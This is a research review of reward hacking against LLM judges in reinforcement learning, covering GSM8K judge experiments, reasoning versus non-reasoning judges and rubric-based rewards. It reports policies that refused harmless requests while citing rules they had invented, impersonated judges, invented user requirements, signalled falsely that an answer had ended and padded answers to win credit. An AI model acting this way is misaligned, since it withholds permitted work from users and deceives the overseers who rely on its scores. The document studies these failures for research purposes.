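A judge with a reference answer is unlikely to accept an ordinary wrong solution, so a policy has to produce something odd to fool it. Without a reference, the judge will often accept ordinary wrong solutions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using eight judges in 12 pairings. The judges saw the problem and the solution and answered yes or no, with no chain of thought. The reward was the judge's confidence in "yes", rescaled to between 0 and 1.

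Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. In one solution that fooled a judge with 7 billion parameters, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Errors like these arose without anyone planting them. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, about 49 of the 64 answers in each early step were wrong. The judge accepted about 27% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones, or roughly 13 wrong and 12 correct answers per step, so training rewarded wrong answers about as often as correct ones from the start.

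These are results for seven of the pairings, with accuracy and acceptance measured on the same 200 held-out problems:

| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
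| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Wang recorded acceptance in 11 of the 12 pairings, and it rose in all 11. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points at any stage of training in any of the 12, and it collapsed under the weaker judges.

To check whether the policies could improve at all, Wang also trained them with the true answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges had held it back. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance, so the judges' errors may not explain its flat results under the better judges. The judges probably did cause the collapses, because the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at about 32% when it trained on the true answers.

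A developer watching only the training data could have missed all this, because the accuracy of the policy's training samples rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang checked four of these pairings at step 50 and found that the policy had mostly become less random. Its samples had moved towards the answers it already gave at temperature zero, and the accuracy of those answers had hardly changed.

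Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same split between acceptance and accuracy with a different training method. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer GSM8K math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the kind it had accepted. Zhou limited the model's reasoning when it answered, to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated in this way, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

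Low accuracy was what made so large a gap possible. In the notation used earlier for correcting a pass rate, where θ is the true share of good answers, s is the share of good answers that the judge accepts and f is its false-positive rate, the judge overstates the policy's accuracy by

p − θ = (1 − θ) · f − θ · (1 − s)

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap is never more than 1 − θ. With 20% of answers correct, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 80 points, and training brought the gap to 74. When the model could reason before answering, it started out 84% correct, which left room for 16 points, and the gap reached 9. So a policy that already solves most of its training prompts can't gain much by fooling the judge. Even with plenty of room, training didn't always lead the model to exploit the judge. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose without any gain in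 accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

Judges that had played no part in training also accepted the new errors. The share of the policy's wrong answers that they accepted rose from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, but only from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. Wang saw little or partial transfer from Qwen judges to a smaller Llama one, so the amount of transfer seems to depend on which judges are involved.

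### The judge's skill and its lead over the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the view that a judge used for training only has to be better than the policy, not good in absolute terms. They write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, similarly models the success of oversight as depending on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees.

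Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The judge reasoned before each verdict and saw the policy's written solution, but neither a reference answer nor the policy's private reasoning. The reward was the share of eight verdicts in the policy's favour. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

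Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. With true answers as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reasoning did not protect the judge, nor did it stop the policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* from learning to deceive.

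When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and cut its responses to under fifty words, the policy exploited the judge faster. This result fits their view and the alternative equally well, because the change made the judge less skilled both in absolute terms and relative to the policy.

Wang tried to separate the two. The judge's skill was the chance that it would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one (its AUC), and its lead over the policy was

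lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

If the lead is what counts, a judge that is further ahead of its policy should hold out at least as long. Wang chose two pairs of runs in advance to test this and counted the steps until the judge was half fooled, the point at which its false-positive rate had covered half the distance from its starting value to 100%:

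| Comparison | Policy and judge | Judge's lead | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 |
| First | 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 |
| Second | 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 |
| Second | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner than the more skilled judge. Across all 12 pairings, more skilled judges also ended up less thoroughly fooled (correlation −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30) and could be due to chance, but 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations really differ. Comparing the two policies under the same judge was also inconclusive. The larger policy took longer to half fool the 3B judge but less time to half fool the 7B judge, and the 7B result disappeared with a lower threshold.

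Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to how well it resisted being fooled. By steps 101–150, the 0.5B policy had raised the 7B Qwen judge's false-positive rate 37% of the way from its starting value to 100%. The figure was 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo judge.

The two experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they tested mostly different conditions. In eleven of Wang's twelve pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the twelfth, the judge was smaller but solved problems about as well, and it came from a different model family. Kenton and colleagues studied a policy that overtook its judge, but didn't compare it with one that did not. Wang's judges also gave verdicts without reasoning, and the policies they judged were far weaker than Gemini.

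For judges at least as strong as the policy, the evidence suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than the policy's. Gao and colleagues also found that policy size hardly mattered, but they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that their curves might not hold for models that could. Kenton and colleagues' policy, which impersonated graders, may be such a model. A stronger policy gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, but it may make them more persuasive, and no experiment here measures which effect is larger. Finding out would require testing one fixed judge against policies ranging from much weaker to much stronger than the judge, then repeating the test with other judges.

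## What happened when policies were trained against reasoning judges

Reasoning judges beat non-reasoning ones on many fixed tests, but a fixed test can't show whether a judge stays reliable when a policy trains against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026 by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University, compared the two kinds of judge directly. The policies answered general requests that have no answer key, such as requests for essays or advice. Those trained against reasoning judges got much higher scores from a stronger judge that didn't supply the reward. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, they found it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade judges that the refusals were correct.

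### How the experiment worked

Liu and colleagues used a large model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did in their work on overoptimization. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They treated its scores as correct by definition and used them both to train smaller judges and to measure the policies. They chose this model partly because its chain of thought is visible and smaller judges can learn from it. They ruled out a Qwen3 model because the smaller judges were all Qwen3 models, and a reference from the same family might have favoured them.

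The training data for the judges consisted of about 164,000 answers from a range of models, each with a score from 0 to 9 from the reference judge. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to predict these scores directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's chains of thought as well as its scores. The researchers then trained them further with GRPO, using this reward:

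r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

Here s is the reference judge's score, ŝ is the smaller judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. An output with no valid score gets a reward of −1. If the reference judge scored an answer 8, the smaller judge's reward is 0.99 for a score of 7, 0.89 for a 5 and 0.21 for a 0. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly. GRPO reduced the share of unusable outputs, such as those in which the judge repeated itself without stopping, from 5% to 10% after imitation alone to under 1%.

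The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 other answers, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, compared with 85.9 for the 4-billion reasoning judge and 89.3 for the 8-billion one. A developer with only these figures could reasonably have picked the non-reasoning judge, since the 8-billion reasoning judge scored only 1.5 points higher and wrote almost 1,000 tokens before each verdict.

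The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps each and the judge's expected score as the reward. A full run took about five days on 32 GPUs, and a reasoning judge needed another 32 GPUs. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts that it hadn't trained on.

Early trials had produced manipulative outputs, so the judges' instructions clearly marked where the policy's answer began and ended, and required a very low score for any answer written to manipulate the judge.

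### Training against non-reasoning judges

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on. The reference judge's scores for these policies rose at first and then fell, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. With a larger training judge, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

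The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. They trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The reward hacking was similar each time, consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that such a penalty had no measurable benefit. The researchers didn't test the penalty with a reasoning judge, so their results don't show whether it would have kept a policy from learning to deceive one.

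### Training against reasoning judges

The policies trained against the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training reward, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too. Those scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested to the researchers that the policies had found an effective strategy.

All 100 inspected outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge used the same strategy. The policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule prohibiting it, and added a passage, presented as an assessment, that praised the refusal.

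In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a rule it had made up, and the reference judge gave the refusal a 9. In its chain of thought, the judge treated the rule as real and found nothing adversarial in the answer. It could have seen that the request was allowed, because the rule appeared only in the policy's own output.

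The researchers then rewrote the judge's instructions several times, sometimes adding rules aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it. Its developers had trained it to resist instructions hidden in text and to prioritize instructions from trusted sources, but that didn't help either.

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave a different result. The reference judge's scores for policies trained against this small judge still peaked and then declined. But the peak was higher and the decline smaller than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, so reasoning made the small judge harder to exploit.

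### Scores on Arena-Hard-V2

The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment's training. The researchers ran the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, which used different prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare the policy's answers with a baseline model's instead of scoring them. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and second to OpenAI's o3 among the 28 models in the published results.

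They also trained a Llama policy against a judge that compared answers in pairs. After training, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge picked the reference judge's preferred answer 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. The policy trained against the non-reasoning version showed severe reward hacking, while the one trained against the reasoning version came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark. These are the scores with and without the benchmark's correction for style:

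| Model | Creative writing, corrected | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, corrected | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on pairwise verdicts | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on single scores | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

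The last row is a far larger Llama-based model, and comparison with it shows how implausible the 8-billion-parameter model's results are as a measure of ability. Without the style correction, the pairwise-trained policy beat every other model in the table by a wide margin. The correction lowered its creative-writing score by 8.4 points and its hard-prompts score by 11, but the policy still ranked second on both.

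The pairwise-trained policy also falsely signaled that its answer had ended and praised its own work. It invented requirements that its own answer met and attributed them to the user. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these requirements as part of the request and mark down the baseline's answer for not meeting them.

Refusals worked much less well on the hard prompts, mostly coding and maths, where the policy trained on single scores got 39.1%. The judge, GPT-4.1, has to write its own solution to these prompts before comparing the answers, and having one may make a refusal look worse. But the pairwise-trained policy scored 86.2% under the same instructions, so writing a solution first didn't protect the judge from invented requirements.

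### What made the difference

To find out why the reasoning judges gave such different results, Liu and colleagues changed how they trained the judges and repeated the policy training. In the table, "high scores" means that the reference judge's scores for the policies kept rising, and "reward hacking" that the training judge's scores rose without a lasting rise in the reference judge's:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Result for the policies |
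|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than full |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |

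The judges trained without an imitation stage never saw the reference judge's chains of thought and learned to reason from the GRPO reward alone. Leaving out imitation lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than a point, which could be chance on a test of 738 answers. But the policies trained against this version of the judge did not get high scores from the reference judge.

The reference judge's rubrics gave the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge the highest agreement in the table but didn't stop the reward hacking. The reference judge wrote each rubric without seeing the policy's answer, so a rubric doesn't show how that judge would respond to a refusal or an invented rule.

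To test the effect of reasoning effort, the researchers had the reference judge produce shorter chains of thought and trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate them. These judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner and hacked more severely than those trained against the medium-effort judge. The judges differed in more than reasoning length, because the low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (about 125,000 against 164,000). The researchers had kept only cases where the reference judge reached the same verdict as at high effort.

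When Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge without special training, the policies quickly received higher rewards from it but improved little according to the reference judge.

These results show that agreement on a fixed test is a poor way to choose a training judge. The 8-billion-parameter judge without imitation and the medium-effort judge both scored 86.0, almost the same as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge, but the three produced different policies. The test measures average agreement on ordinary answers, while the policy's training eventually depends on how the judge scores unusual ones.

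### Better supervision or shared blind spots

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective when the aim is to score highly with the reference judge, and suggest that teaching a judge how to reach a verdict may be critical. Their results partly support the broader view that reasoning judges supervise better. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge held up better than its non-reasoning counterpart when policies were trained against it, though both eventually failed, and more reasoning effort was associated with better results.

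However, a smaller judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also learn its mistakes, and this would look like success in the experiment. If the policy exploits a mistake that only the training judge makes, the reference judge's score falls, and the researchers see reward hacking. If it exploits a mistake that both judges make, both scores rise, just as they would if its essays had improved.

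Mistakes shared by the reasoning judges and the reference judge explain the final scores better than improved supervision does. The Llama policy's refusals were plainly useless, so the reference judge was wrong to score them highly. The jump after 700 steps fits a policy that found a trick better than one whose writing steadily improved. The gains also depended on imitating the reference judge's reasoning, as would be expected if imitation passes on that judge's weaknesses. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the reference judge's scores, which may not have been enough to teach them how it reacts to an invented rule.

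Even if this explanation is right, reasoning may still help a judge reject the crude tricks that work on a non-reasoning judge. The policy would then have to find a trick good enough to fool the reference judge too. The policy may also have made real progress in the first several hundred steps, when the reference judge's scores rose slowly. The paper reports no human ratings of outputs from before or after the jump, so the size of any real improvement is unknown.

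If the training judge was trained to imitate a stronger model, high scores from that stronger model are weak evidence that the policy has improved.

The study doesn't establish how common such shared mistakes are. It used only one reference judge, and its strongest result comes from one policy. The policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, and the researchers suspect that the starting model was the reason. The pairwise experiment used only the Llama policy and judges of one size. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the outside judge. GPT-4.1's errors therefore show that the problem extends beyond gpt-oss-120b, but judges from other companies might not make the same errors.

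Evidence from mathematics suggests that other judges would also accept some of the wrong answers that fool a training judge. Zhou's policy learned to give wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and Zhou showed those answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. In one run on the full test set, the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44% before training to 55% after it. Of the 255 answers that newly gained acceptance from all three, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted. The policy hadn't trained against the Llama or Gemma judges, so their errors can't be explained by a training judge that had copied them.

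### Later experiments

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that used similar judges and got the opposite ranking. The researchers trained policies to write stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on Reddit readers' votes on stories, that gave verdicts without reasoning. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. The researchers then used it to label more pairs, and trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels, with and without reasoning.

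At each training step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and learned to favour the one its judge preferred. The researchers used the reference judge's comparisons to give each version of the policy an Elo rating. At every judge size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often on fixed pairs than the non-reasoning judge did. But training with the non-reasoning judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

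The average lead was 126 points at each policy's peak, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The largest was 302 points, or about 85%, for an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The lead was statistically clear in five of the eight policy comparisons, although the analysis didn't account for variation between repeated training runs. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, falling an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the other policies.

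Larger policies reached their peak ratings sooner when they were trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, while the 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion policy at about step 130. With the non-reasoning judge, larger policies got higher ratings. These runs suggest that a reasoning judge can stop improving a stronger policy earlier in training, but they don't show what the policies were exploiting.

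More training didn't always make a reasoning judge better at supervising policies. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between steps 250 and 300 of its own training, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with agreement scores, but here it occurred within a single judge.

The reasoning judges in this experiment learned only from a reward for correct verdicts. They couldn't have imitated the reference judge's reasoning, because it didn't write any. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without imitation, and the policies trained against those judges did poorly too. In both experiments, the reference judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained by judges that had learned to work the way it did, by reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment and by answering directly in this one.

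Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the non-reasoning judges and the reference judge share preferences unrelated to good writing. They didn't test it, but two of their checks are consistent with it. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it chose the story from the non-reasoning judge's policy 42 times, no better than chance. One of the highly rated policies also began 94% of its stories with the same line. The two kinds of judge differed in training method too, since the reasoning judges learned by GRPO and the others by supervised fine-tuning.

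Writing a short critique instead of a long chain of thought doesn't clearly make a judge better for training either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using two judges that marked answers against rubrics. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained policies. In 16 comparisons, policies trained on verdicts alone scored higher than those trained with a critique before the verdict eight times, lower seven times, and the same once.

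Asking for the critique after the verdict gave the highest score in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes the critique first, an inaccurate critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. That would explain why asking for the critique last worked better than asking for it first, but not why it worked better than asking for no critique, because text written after a verdict can't change it. The second difference must come from the different wording of the instructions or from chance. Many of the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

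The choice of judge may also matter less for some kinds of training. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared policies trained against three judges that used the same rubrics. The judges were a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model and a leading commercial model. The resulting policies received similar scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6. *QUBRIC* argues that a judge's reliability in applying a rubric matters more than its general ability. However, if policies can also deceive outside judges, similar scores from an AI grader don't show that all three policies were sound.

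Researchers need a task with known answers to measure how much of a policy's gain under a reasoning judge is real. In the Google DeepMind experiment on maths problems, training against the judge taught the policy to solve more problems before its accuracy began to fall, but the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with whether the answers were correct. Kenton and colleagues could tell when accuracy peaked only because they had the correct answers.

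## Rubrics as rewards and how to measure their exploitation

When a rubric supplies the reward, researchers can check the judge's mark on every criterion. Several groups have used these marks to measure how much of a policy's gain comes from fooling the judge and how much from gaps in the rubric.

### Why developers adopted rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented rubrics as a middle ground between checking answers with a program, which works for few tasks, and using a reward model, which needs many human comparisons to train and tends to reward length and formatting.

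Researchers at Scale AI had a model write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using a reference answer for each. One prompt asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending the safe dose, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first, and a combined 8 for the working, the patient's data and the interpretation of a lab result. A doctor could read and correct this list, but could not do the same with the numbers inside a reward model.

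"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B using rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on an overall mark out of ten, this raised the HealthBench score by up to a relative 31%. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so part of the gain there may come from the judge's errors. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem.

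Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on a judge's overall marks scored 23.9% on HealthBench, or 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer. Policies trained with rubrics written from the reference answers scored 35.9%. In that last run, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single score, which worked better overall than adding up separate marks.

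The method spread quickly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list creative writing, healthcare and scientific assistance among its uses. Developers also add rubrics to tasks that have an answer key. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes maths rubrics that penalize faulty steps even when the final answer is correct.

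### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, examined what policies learn from such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using the rubric score described earlier as the reward. For each subject, they ran training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning model that Liu and colleagues used as their reference judge. All runs had the same training settings.

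A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the policies' answers on the same criteria. Because the answers and rubrics were the same, any gap between the reward and the panel's score had to come from differences in how the judges applied the rubrics.

Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of its errors were giving undeserved credit, which it did on 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria.

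### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. Every 25 training steps, they collected its answers to 300 test prompts and calculated

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

Here w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge gives credit now but didn't at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 50, and all three panel models reject a subset with a total weight of 20, the rate is 40%.

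| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of what the judge had newly credited. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so larger policies were no less prone to the problem.

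HealthBench scores graded by GPT-4.1 showed a similar split. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b finished at 0.316. These are single runs, so the small decline is less certain than the gap between the two policies.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more errors. Suppose 40 of 100 new credits are wrong in one period and 40 of 62 are wrong in a later one. The rate rises from 40% to 65% only because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects.

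The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 marks, using the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, gpt-oss-120b 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. The panel was not clearly better than gpt-oss-120b, so some of the 15–21% may be cases where the training judge was right. GPT-4o-mini scored only four points below gpt-oss-120b, but its exploitation rate ended at least three times as high, so a fixed test was again a poor guide to what would happen in training.

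### How judges misread criteria

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each error in a sentence, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The answer must give the maximum daily dose and warn about alcohol. It gives only the dose. |
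| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer must say that antibiotics don't work against colds. It only recommends rest and fluids. |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The answer must say that iron tablets can cause constipation. It says they can upset the stomach. |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers suggest that the errors reflect a general difficulty in marking against rubrics. The mix may look more uniform than it is, because the same AI models described and sorted all the cases.

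A policy can earn credit from these errors by touching loosely on many topics. It doesn't need a trick as elaborate as the invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Vague wording makes a rubric easier to exploit. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, had a model write answers that scored well on AI-written rubrics while being as useless as possible. Of the 12,147 exploits they collected, a third depended on how the judge read a loosely worded criterion. When a criterion uses a phrase such as "mentions that", a judge can reasonably give credit for a single keyword, so the rubric is as much at fault as the judge. Another third contained wrong content that no criterion penalized.

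Dai and colleagues also classed nearly 99% of the generated question-and-rubric pairs as hackable, but their standard was demanding. They counted a pair as hackable unless an honest answer, written without seeing the rubric, scored at least 0.20 higher than the useless one.

### What rubrics leave out

Even a judge that reads every criterion correctly will reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is bad about it. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to those from the original model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without.

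With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The same three models judged both times, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. These are the panel's average scores without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
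| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's and contained more false claims. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. After training, answers satisfied 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for correctness or omission, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add such disclaimers to almost any medical answer.

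Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. Gunjal and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when they removed the criteria meant to catch particular faults and their policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspected that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which faults would matter.

A better judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.95 for gpt-oss-120b. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. Misread criteria therefore seem to account for more than half of the harm under the weak judge, and omissions probably caused much of the rest.

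The 78.4% figure needs some caution, partly because no doctors made the comparison. For judging without a rubric, the panel was also instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medicine, but they penalize the style that training had produced.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, for which doctors wrote the rubrics and gave more weight to avoiding faults. On these prompts the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the original model in 57% of cases where both comparisons had a clear winner. HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, so the trained policy's higher score there doesn't show whether its answers were better overall.

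### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

A rubric can include the most important criterion and still give it too little weight. Under the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose gets 17 of the 22 points, even though the question was about the dose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's HealthBench score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

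The researchers then put the training criteria into groups without changing a word, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met everything in it:

R = Σ W · G / Σ W

W is the total weight of a group, and G is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. If the bicarbonate rubric had the formula and the dose in one group, the answer would lose 10 points instead of 5 for missing the dose, and would get 12 of 22.

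Training with grouped criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. The full method also gave each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, and reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

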